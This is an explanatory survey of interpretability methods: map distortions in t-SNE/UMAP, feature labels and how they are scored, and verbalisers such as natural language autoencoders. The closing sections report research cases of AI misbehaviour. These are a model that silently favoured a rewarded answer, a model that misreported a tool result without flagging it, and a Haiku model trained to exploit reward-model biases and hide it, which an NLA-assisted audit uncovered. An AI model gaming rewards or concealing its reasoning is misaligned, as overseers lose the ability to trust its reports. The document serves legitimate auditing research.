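Three points at distance 1 from one another form an equilateral triangle. The only point in the plane equally far from all three corners is the centre, which is 0.58 from each, so a fourth point there cannot be at distance 1 from all three. In three dimensions, the fourth point can sit 0.82 above the centre, which makes all six distances 1. A flat map of these four points must distort at least one distance. If it places them at the corners of a square with sides of 1, for example, the diagonals are 1.41.

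In d dimensions, at most d + 1 points can all be the same distance from one another, as Li and Mossel (2026) note in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*. A layer with 4,000 coordinates can therefore hold 4,001 such points. Nearly equal distances are enough to cause trouble, and they are common in high-dimensional spaces, where almost perpendicular vectors of length 1 are all about 1.41 apart.

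Li and Mossel worked out which map of equidistant points minimises t-SNE's loss. All the p values are equal, so the loss is lowest when all the q values are equal too. With more than three points on a page, this happens only if every point lies on the same spot. Gradient descent may stop at another layout that looks more informative but has a higher loss.

A two-dimensional map can't preserve some patterns of neighbours, even if it doesn't have to preserve distances. Suppose one activation vector has six neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other. If a map draws all six within a distance r of the first, at least two of them must be within r of each other and will look like neighbours. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) proved that for nearly all patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed grows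 roughly as the logarithm of the number of points. Real data are more orderly than a random pattern, but they found similar growth for data with clear clusters.

### Inferences to avoid

The size of a cluster on a t-SNE map doesn't reliably show how varied its members are. If two groups of activation vectors are far apart and have the same shape and number of points, but one is ten times as spread out as the other, the widths σᵢ in the larger group will also be ten times as large. The p values inside the two groups will therefore match, and the groups will look alike on the map.

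In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) measured this problem in data on gene activity in single cells. For comparison, they trained a network to fit the data to the outline of an elephant while roughly preserving distances. On all three datasets, the elephant-shaped plot reflected the spread of the cell types better than t-SNE or UMAP did.

Distances between clusters are unreliable too. For each cell type, Chari and Pachter ranked the other types by distance, once in the original data and once on the maps. The correlation between the rankings was 0.4 or lower, and sometimes the order was reversed. *Ptolemy* (2026), which presents a UMAP-based map of data analyses, allows readers to conclude that two distant items are unrelated, but not that they are twice as unrelated as another pair. The reversed rankings suggest that it is unsafe even to judge which of two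 clusters is farther from a third.

Clusters that are far apart on a t-SNE map can be barely separated in the original data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, point out that adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE objective unchanged. Each exponential in p(j|i) is multiplied by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels from the fraction. Suppose squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them, so points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 1,000 gives 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances now differ by only 0.4%, but the possible t-SNE maps are the same for both datasets.

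Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the original's. UMAP also produced similar clusters for both, though in different positions. The impostor's distances have the same order as the original's but differ much less from one another, and its map does not show this change.

A point that is far from the others in the data may not look isolated on a t-SNE map. The same paper proves that t-SNE cannot place one point further from the others than about 3.3 times the width of the group they form (or 3.3 units, if the group is less than one unit wide). In practice the gap is usually much smaller. On a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart.

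Sometimes the clusters themselves are artefacts. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points at almost equal distances from one another and changed the distances by about 1% or less. The resulting t-SNE maps showed very different patterns. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, found that data spread symmetrically around a centre has infinitely many layouts at which the gradient is zero, and that these can contain spurious clusters. Their main theorem depends on two conjectures, and a zero gradient doesn't guarantee that the algorithm would settle on such a layout.

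Real clusters can also disappear from a map. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters correctly. When they added one point at the overall mean, it became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters merged on the new map.

Rerunning the algorithm is only a partial check of a layout. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters and outliers change from run to run on some datasets, but on others the layout is extremely stable even though it fits noise.

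### The defence of exploratory maps

Chari and Pachter concluded that these maps are counter-productive even for exploring data, partly because their elephant-shaped map was about as faithful as t-SNE and UMAP by their measures. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those results but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve.

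Lause and colleagues instead looked at each cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map. With t-SNE and UMAP, over 90% of these neighbours were of the same cell type, against less than 62% with PCA and the elephant. The cell types came from earlier cluster analyses, which might have favoured methods that draw clusters, so they repeated the comparison on simulated data with known types and reached the same conclusion. A point's neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP map are therefore probably of the same kind. However, on every map, fewer than 40% of a cell's nearest neighbours in the original data were still among its ten nearest.

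This convincingly answers the elephant example, but Chari and Pachter also argue that users cannot tell structure from distortion unless they already know what the data should look like. Lause and colleagues reply that a map only has to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test on the original data. De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak, compare maps to microscopes and mention a map of abstracts that revealed an unexpected cluster of retracted papers. They recommend trying several methods and settings, and advise against running further analyses on the two map coordinates.

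Both sides agree that a map cannot confirm anything. Their remaining disagreement matters more for neural networks than for cells, because biologists can often compare a cluster with known cell types, while nobody has a list of the concepts a layer should contain. A researcher who sees a new cluster should at least compare distances within and between the groups in the original activation vectors.

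### A character count on a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists only of tokens. The researchers suspected that the model's representations had a particular shape, then visualized that shape and tested it.

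Ten sparse features responded to particular ranges of the count, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and usually two were active at a time. This first suggested that the features marked off stretches of a continuous curve. Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the residual stream vectors at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of their variance. The averages formed a twisting curve similar to a helix when plotted on the first three components.

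A linear probe would not have revealed this shape. One trained after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model stores the count along a straight line. On a line, 150 values would either be too close together to distinguish or require some very long vectors. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without needing very long vectors or so many dimensions. Because the curve bends, vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for counts further apart point in partly opposite directions, and beyond that the similarity becomes positive again.

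The picture alone would be weak evidence, because the researchers chose the variable in advance and averaged away everything else, and the averages for any smoothly changing quantity trace out some curve. They therefore intervened on the model by erasing the directions that span the curve. This greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise.

In a more precise test, the prompt ended 42 characters into a line with a limit of 50, leaving too little room for the next word, "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they altered only the six-dimensional part, so later layers do use the position on the curve. A lens is poor at finding such a representation, since almost no numbers appeared in the J-lens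 when another Claude model was keeping its lines to a fixed width.

Individual tokens' vectors may follow a curve far less closely than their averages do. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared individual tokens' vectors with a fixed helix for counts from 20 to 300. The helix accounted for only 18% of the variation in the base model, though it fit much better over a narrower range. A plot that shows a clean curve through averages should therefore be accompanied by a plot of the individual points.

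### Asking how two clusters differ

Gurnee and colleagues knew which variable to look for, but often a map shows two clusters without showing what separates them. *Interactive Explanations of Internal Representations of Neural Network Layers*, by Nauta, van Putten and colleagues, presents InterVENE, a tool that lets the user draw a loop around each of two groups on a UMAP map. InterVENE then trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict from the original input features which group a point belongs to. The default limit of three questions in a row keeps the tree readable.

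The researchers tried the method on a small network that predicts whether comatose patients will recover after a cardiac arrest. The data covered 518 patients, with 42 measurements from each patient's brain-wave recording. The map of the last hidden layer showed one cluster of patients with a good predicted outcome and another with a poor one. A decision tree assigned patients to these clusters with 91% accuracy. It split first on bursts of activity, which the neurologist in the study found plausible. A second tree, restricted to 11 measurements that are easier for doctors to interpret, was 84% accurate and split first on Shannon entropy, a measure of the signal's irregularity.

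The poor-outcome cluster had two parts, and a tree based mainly on the skewness of the signal separated them with 91% accuracy. The neurologist could not see this difference in the recordings. It might be a pattern doctors had missed, but the tree's accuracy does not show that the two parts are separate clusters. A tree could also accurately separate the left and right halves of a single cluster, because a point's position depends on its measurements.

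The tree also never uses the activation vectors. It describes how the selected patients differ, but the network may rely on some other difference between them. Changing a patient's entropy value while holding the other measurements fixed, and rerunning the network, would test whether the network responds to the property the tree selected. Only two people, the neurologist and a machine learning expert, took part in the evaluation, so it is better evidence that the tool can prompt useful questions than that its answers are right.

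## Naming a feature in words and testing the name

InterVENE's decision trees describe a group of inputs using existing measurements. A label instead describes inputs with a short phrase in ordinary words, such as "rain" or "days of the week", and is attached to a neuron, a direction or a sparse autoencoder feature. Labels let researchers search through millions of features, but researchers can't tell whether a label is true just by reading it.

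### What a label claims

Testing a label requires a statement of what would make it false. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat a label as the set E of all inputs it describes. If f(x) is the feature's activation on input x, the label is true when

f(x) > 0 if and only if x is in E

Labels are rarely perfect, and precision and recall measure how well they fit. Precision is the share of described inputs that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating inputs that the label describes. Suppose the label "rain" describes 100 sentences in a test set. If the feature activates on 80 of them and on 80 other sentences, the precision is 0.8 and the recall is 0.5.

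People often also take a label such as "rain" to mean that the network uses the feature to represent rain. As with probes, testing this claim requires an intervention.

### Overlap with outlined objects

Both claims depend on what the words in the label cover. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) defined each word through pictures. Its dataset, Broden, marks where about 1,200 concepts appear in photographs, usually pixel by pixel. The concepts include colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes.

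For each neuron k in an image classifier, the method finds the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all places in the pictures. It then enlarges the neuron's activation map to the size of the picture x and keeps the region above the threshold, M_k(x). If L_c(x) is the region marked with concept c, the score is the intersection over union:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

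Both sums run over the pictures. The neuron gets the label of the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

This is a lenient rule. Suppose a neuron's regions cover 500 pixels, lamps cover 600, and 50 pixels belong to both. The union is 1,050 pixels and the IoU is 0.048, so the neuron counts as a lamp detector even though 90% of its region lies outside lamps. But low scores are partly unavoidable. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the neuron's region covers 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if the whole region lies inside the concept. Clear cases score higher, such as the dog neuron with an IoU of 0.216 and the train neuron with 0.293 that Bau and colleagues show.

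People checked the labels for neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier trained here to recognise places, by judging whether each label described most of the image patches that activated the neuron most strongly. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden, the method's dataset, has few words for the simple patterns those neurons detect, and the method cannot suggest a concept that is missing from its dataset.

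The same scores gave early evidence that neurons in image classifiers match concepts better than random directions do. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer, the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

### Letting a language model write the label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, replaced the fixed list of concepts with labels written by GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), describe the procedure. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and kept the 20 that most strongly activated a given neuron. GPT-4 received these texts with the activation at each token and wrote a short label for the neuron. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then predicted the neuron's activation at each token of some text from only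 the label and the text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose the label is "rain", and the neuron's activations on "Bring", "an", "umbrella" and "pouring" are 0, 0, 0 and 8. If the simulator predicts 0, 0, 4 and 8, the correlation is 0.87, although the prediction for "umbrella" is wrong. Correlation also ignores scale, so predictions of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would get a perfect score of 1.

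OpenAI's summary of the same title reports labels for all 307,200 neurons in the model. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Bills and colleagues raised it to 0.718 by labeling directions instead of neurons. They alternated between writing a label for a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the label better. But this procedure searches for directions that are easy to label, and the network may not use them.

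### A broad label with a perfect score

Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues calculated the score from ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The error shows up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If 0.1% of texts contain it, the chance of this happening is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label will almost always get a perfect score, even though one of the two years it names does not activate the neuron.

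To find such errors, Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences that fitted each label, and a search of a large text collection found other sentences that activated the neuron. The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday, and also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia. The test is somewhat strict, because it counts any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had seen only the examples with the strongest activations when it wrote the labels. Even so, simulation scores did not predict accuracy among these 300 labels. Their correlation with the combined measure of precision and recall was −0.1.

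Some labels are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the words "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items" could include all Italian food or only what goes on a pizza. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language, which would make them precise but harder for most people to read.

### Asking which texts activate the feature

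Later scoring methods include more texts that do not activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two that are now common. In detection, a judge model reads the label and decides which of several texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate it. The paper used 100 activating texts per feature, drawn evenly from the whole range of activations, and 100 others. In a typical experiment on sparse autoencoder features, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

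A label can score well on one test and poorly on the other. One feature's label described verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing because it helped the judge recognise that words like "is" were the right tokens. It scored only 0.43 on detection because nearly every text contains such a verb and the label does not specify which ones count.

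Labels based only on top examples tend to be too narrow, but using a wider range of examples can hide the pattern. Paulo and colleagues give one feature for each case.

| Feature | Examples used to write the label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers, in several senses | Strongest only | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffers, in several senses | Whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food and leftovers | Strongest only | 0.89 | 0.89 |
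| Food and leftovers | Whole range | 0.57 | 0.54 |

For the second feature, the label written from the wider range described prepositions and articles but not food. Writing a label from each set and keeping the one that scores better would have avoided both mistakes.

Random texts make detection easy, as they did for the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested. Paulo and colleagues suggest instead using texts that activate similar features, and cite work in which many labels failed to distinguish similar features from each other.

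These methods appeal largely because they are cheap. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Human checks cost much more. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) budgets about $2.20 to test one label with three raters and 180 inputs. At that budget, the estimated correlation still has an expected error of around 25%.

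### Right about inputs, wrong about effects

Bills and colleagues also defined a score based on intervention. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(mean)

D is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the altered probabilities are from the original ones. D(mean) is the divergence when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. A score of 1 means the predictions can replace the neuron without changing the output, and 0 means they do no better than that average. Because this takes a lot of compute, the scoring mostly relied on correlation.

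Huang and colleagues used pairs of prompts to test how groups of neurons affect a model's answers. If a group represents years, copying its activations from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. On most of their tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels changed the answer about as rarely as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant tokens changed it much more often, so the layer contained neurons with the right effect that couldn't be found from the labels. However, no single neuron was enough to change an answer in any task, so even a perfect label for one neuron might fail this test.

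A label can also describe a feature's effects on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) based labels on the words that a feature makes more likely. It found these words by multiplying the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with an activation vector, or by strengthening the feature and recording which tokens gained most. One feature activated on sentences about business competition but promoted words about war. Neither "business" nor "war" alone explains this feature, which seems to help the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

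To test whether a label described what activates a feature, researchers had a language model use the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. To test whether the label described the feature's effect on output, they strengthened the feature while the model being studied generated text, did the same with two random features, and asked a judge which set of texts matched the label. Labels based on activating examples usually did better on the first test and labels based on outputs on the second, often by a wide margin. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

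Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label for 100 features by hand. The labels were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and in the other 23% the output label was more general.

Paulo and colleagues turned the output test into a continuous score:

S = E[log p(label | steered text)] − E[log p(label | ordinary text)]

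Here p is the probability that a judge model gives to the label after reading the text. If steering typically raises p from 0.02 to 0.08, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. Very strong steering can make the model repeat one word, which is easy to label, so scores are comparable only at equal steering strength. One feature made the model write about reputation but had no simple description in terms of its inputs. More generally, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores, so a poor score on inputs may mean that the label should describe the feature's effect on outputs instead.

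### Labels from blank pictures and experiments

Steering can also produce the label itself. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) studied models that combine an image encoder with a language model. They gave the encoder a blank white picture, added a sparse autoencoder feature's direction at every position, and prompted the language model to describe the picture. For comparison, they had the same model label each feature from the five pictures that activated it most, shown with heatmaps. To test the labels, they had an image generator draw each one. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a drawing activates the feature more than a random photograph does.

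| Source of the label | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a blank picture | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top pictures with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Both together | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone did worst, but it avoided the common mistake of naming an animal when the feature represents the background. For one feature, top pictures led to the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of a dense cluster of thin branches. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 InternVL3 features on which the two methods differed most. Labels from top pictures with heatmaps made this mistake in 125 cases, and adding steering reduced that only to 117. Hiding the inactive parts of the pictures, without steering, reduced it to 19.

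The AUROC does not reliably detect this mistake. A drawing of a bird on a branch also contains a branch, so it can activate a branch feature and make the wrong label look right.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, treat each label as a hypothesis. Their method selects neurons that respond much more strongly to some pictures than to most others, and groups the pictures that activate each neuron most. It proposes labels for each group from a list of concepts, generates pictures of each label, and measures how often they strongly activate the neuron. For one neuron in a ResNet-18 classifier, the rate was 26% for "small round beards" and 98% for "curly dense coat", so the method could reject the first label and keep the second. The average rate in a ResNet-50 was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method. Part of this lead arises because the method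 filters its labels with the same kind of test. The rate also resembles precision without recall, so a label that covers only some of what the neuron detects can still score close to 100%.

Editing a picture could test whether the feature responds to the bird or the branch. In MAIA, an earlier system that Atkinson and Feucht describe, a language model proposes a test, edits pictures, examines the resulting activations and plans the next test. It could remove the bird, keep the branch and check whether the feature still responds.

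### When the feature fires but does less

A label can also become inaccurate when the data change. OpenAI warned of this in its summary because its labels describe correlations in one collection of text. One example is the BERT neuron that seemed, from the inputs that activated it, to have a different meaning in each dataset.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) had GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A sparse autoencoder found features that responded strongly when a particular name was the answer. Erasing one of these features reduced the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7 logits, compared with a typical lead of 3.7. Munigety then changed the wording, the other content words and the names. The features' effects became much weaker, even where their activations followed the same pattern as before. A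 label could therefore have passed a detection test on the new sentences even though it no longer described what the feature did.

The features were also less important than one would expect from their labels. With fifteen of them erased at once, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly, so it must have had other ways to identify the name. This small study covers one model and one task, but it is a good reason to repeat intervention tests, as well as detection tests, on new data.

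### The argument for new words

Some labels may fail because no existing word fits. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, perhaps because it had detected a pattern that human players had no concept for. Researchers have also extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, which suggests that people can learn at least some of these concepts.

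Naming a feature with a familiar word can hide differences between the model's concept and the human one. In 2017 OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activation correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. They add that a short new word can combine with other words, unlike a paragraph of description. Useful words tend to be general enough to apply often and specific enough to be informative.

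One objection is that the difference will disappear as models improve, since they already share many more human concepts than they used to. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models still react to meaningless changes in a prompt in ways nobody can explain, and that systems with superhuman abilities will probably have more concepts that people lack. Other critics want a complete map of a model's circuits instead. The reply is that such maps don't scale well, and that a complete wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system has not been enough to understand the worm.

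A third objection is that existing words suffice if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but point out how awkward it would be to talk about houses without the word "house". This weakens the claim in their title, because it makes new words a matter of convenience. Readers also still have to learn what a new word such as "sentiment_M" means from examples or descriptions, which can mislead in all the ways described above. The main advantage of a new word is that it doesn't suggest a wrong meaning at the start.

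### Training a new word

Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea by adding words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. Each new word w has an embedding E_w, the vector that represents it at the model's input. Training changes only this vector:

minimise over E_w: E[loss(x, y_c, y_r)]

Here x is a prompt containing the new word, y_c is a response that fits the intended meaning, and y_r is one that does not. The loss falls as y_c becomes more likely relative to y_r. Since nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

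The first word replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met the length limits with "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word. The second word was a request for variety. When guessing a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

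These two words taught the model human concepts, so they are evidence more about control than about understanding. A third word, good_M, was meant to capture a concept of the model's own. Gemma wrote several responses to each prompt and scored them, and the researchers trained good_M on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. Gemma then wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was "extremely good_M", but refused when asked for one that was "extremely not good_M", which fits its tendency to give refusals low scores. Its average scores for the two kinds of response were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

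The model could therefore combine the new word with "extremely" and "not", although it had not seen the negative in training. But the difference in scores is modest, and the ordinary word "good" might produce a similar one, so researchers would need to compare the two words to show that the new one captures something different. The new word also names a pattern in Gemma's judgments, not a particular neuron or direction. To name a feature this way, researchers could train a word on texts that activate the feature strongly and weakly, then test it on new inputs and with interventions, as they would any other label.

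## Translating an activation directly into prose

A verbaliser is a language model that takes an activation vector as input and describes the whole vector in prose, rather than a single feature as a label does. Nobody has to choose a feature first. Unlike a lens's list of words, the description can also include how several ideas relate.

Errors are harder to trace when one model does both the extraction and the display. With a probe and a bar, a researcher can check the score and then the bar, but a verbaliser produces no score to check. If it described the umbrella sentence as "a warning about snow", it might have failed to detect rain in the vector, or it might have detected rain and then written something else. The researcher couldn't tell which from the description. The verbaliser also learned a lot about umbrellas and weather in training, so it could write something plausible while using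 very little of the vector.

### Putting a vector into a prompt

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a form of activation patching that moves a vector from the model under study, the target model, into a second model, usually a copy of the target. The copy receives a prompt such as "What is the name of the city?" with a placeholder. The target's vector replaces the copy's own vector at the placeholder, and the copy continues the text from there. Since the copy already works with vectors of this kind, it may be able to put this one into words. The usual test is generous because it repeats the procedure at every layer of the copy and counts a success if any output contains the correct answer.

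LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a second model, the verbaliser, to answer questions about a first model's activation vectors. The researchers instruct the first model to behave in some way, such as talking about quantum mechanics, and record its activation vectors in the conversation. They then train the verbaliser on questions about those vectors whose answers follow from the instruction.

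Activation Oracles, by Karvonen and colleagues (2025), extend this training to about a million examples. The added tasks include yes-or-no classification and predicting the tokens around the stored vectors. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how the vectors enter the oracle. The oracle keeps its own vector r at the placeholder and adds the direction of the target's vector h, rescaled to the length of r:

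r′ = r + ‖r‖ h / ‖h‖

If r = (3, 4) and h = (0, 2), r has length 5 and h points along the second axis, so r′ = (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The result would be the same for h = (0, 20), so the oracle cannot distinguish a vector from one that scores ten times as high on every direction.

LatentQA and Activation Oracles depend on training questions with known answers, which researchers have for only a narrow range of properties.

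### A round trip through English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, published by Anthropic in May 2026) describes a method that doesn't need known answers. It scores a description by whether a second model can rebuild the vector from it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) therefore has one part that writes the description and another that rebuilds the vector, both built from copies of the target model.

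The verbaliser V receives a fixed prompt that asks for four or five short pieces of text about a vector, with the vector h itself in place of one token's starting vector. It writes a description z. The reconstructor R contains only the layers up to the one that h came from. It processes z inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map converts its activation vector at the last token into an estimate of h. Training minimises the reconstruction loss

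L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

averaged over many texts and over the descriptions that V writes. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

where h̄ is the average activation vector. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average produces a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gets this down to 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. All vectors have their length set to 1 beforehand, so an NLA, like an oracle, describes only the direction of h.

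Training can't begin with plain copies of the target model, because a copy has never received a middle-layer vector at its input and writes nonsense about it. The researchers therefore used a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the features that a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activation vectors, and the reconstructor to produce the vectors from the summaries. This usually gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

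From then on the two parts train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because it chooses discrete words, and the loss has no gradient with respect to those choices. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same vector, and each gets the reward −‖h − R(z)‖². If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from the style it had after the warm start. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

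The loss does not require a description to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up.

### From a rabbit to a mouse

To test whether the descriptions are connected to what the model does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit.

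The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, scaled the difference between the two results and added it to the model's activation vector at the line break. When they scaled the difference up enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

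The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might have made that word more likely without changing any plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of the activation and steered the model with the difference between the vectors for the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model uses to decide. But the setup was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

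The researchers also checked an NLA against an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA, it had worked out 491 in advance and used that answer instead of the tool's. The graph supported this, showing that features for "ends in 91" were active before the tool ran and outweighed those for "ends in 92".

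The NLA's descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from but does not settle what the mentions of deception meant.

### An audit with a planted motive

A harder test is whether NLAs help auditors find something they don't already know. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score responses during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting reward model biases.

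Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that without access to the training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same kind of general text found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs trained at a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

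The improvement is useful, but an agent that fails in at least 85% of attempts cannot clear a model of suspicion. The NLA's information also may not have come from the activation vector. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights contained the Oxford study and could have produced a mention of it. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the model under investigation had the same knowledge, but it weakens the evidence that descriptions reflect what a vector contains. Giving the same verbaliser vectors from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help separate the two sources.

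### Does good reconstruction make a description true?

It is tempting to trust an NLA because its descriptions allow another model to rebuild the vector. Written out, the argument is:

1. The reconstructor receives no information about the vector except the description.
2. It rebuilds the vector well.
3. So the description carries information that identifies this vector among others.
4. It carries that information through its ordinary meaning.
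5. A description that identifies a vector through its ordinary meaning describes it truly.
6. So the description is true.

The argument is sound up to the claim that descriptions identify vectors, at least on average. An FVE of 0.7 still leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and we can infer little about any one description from an average.

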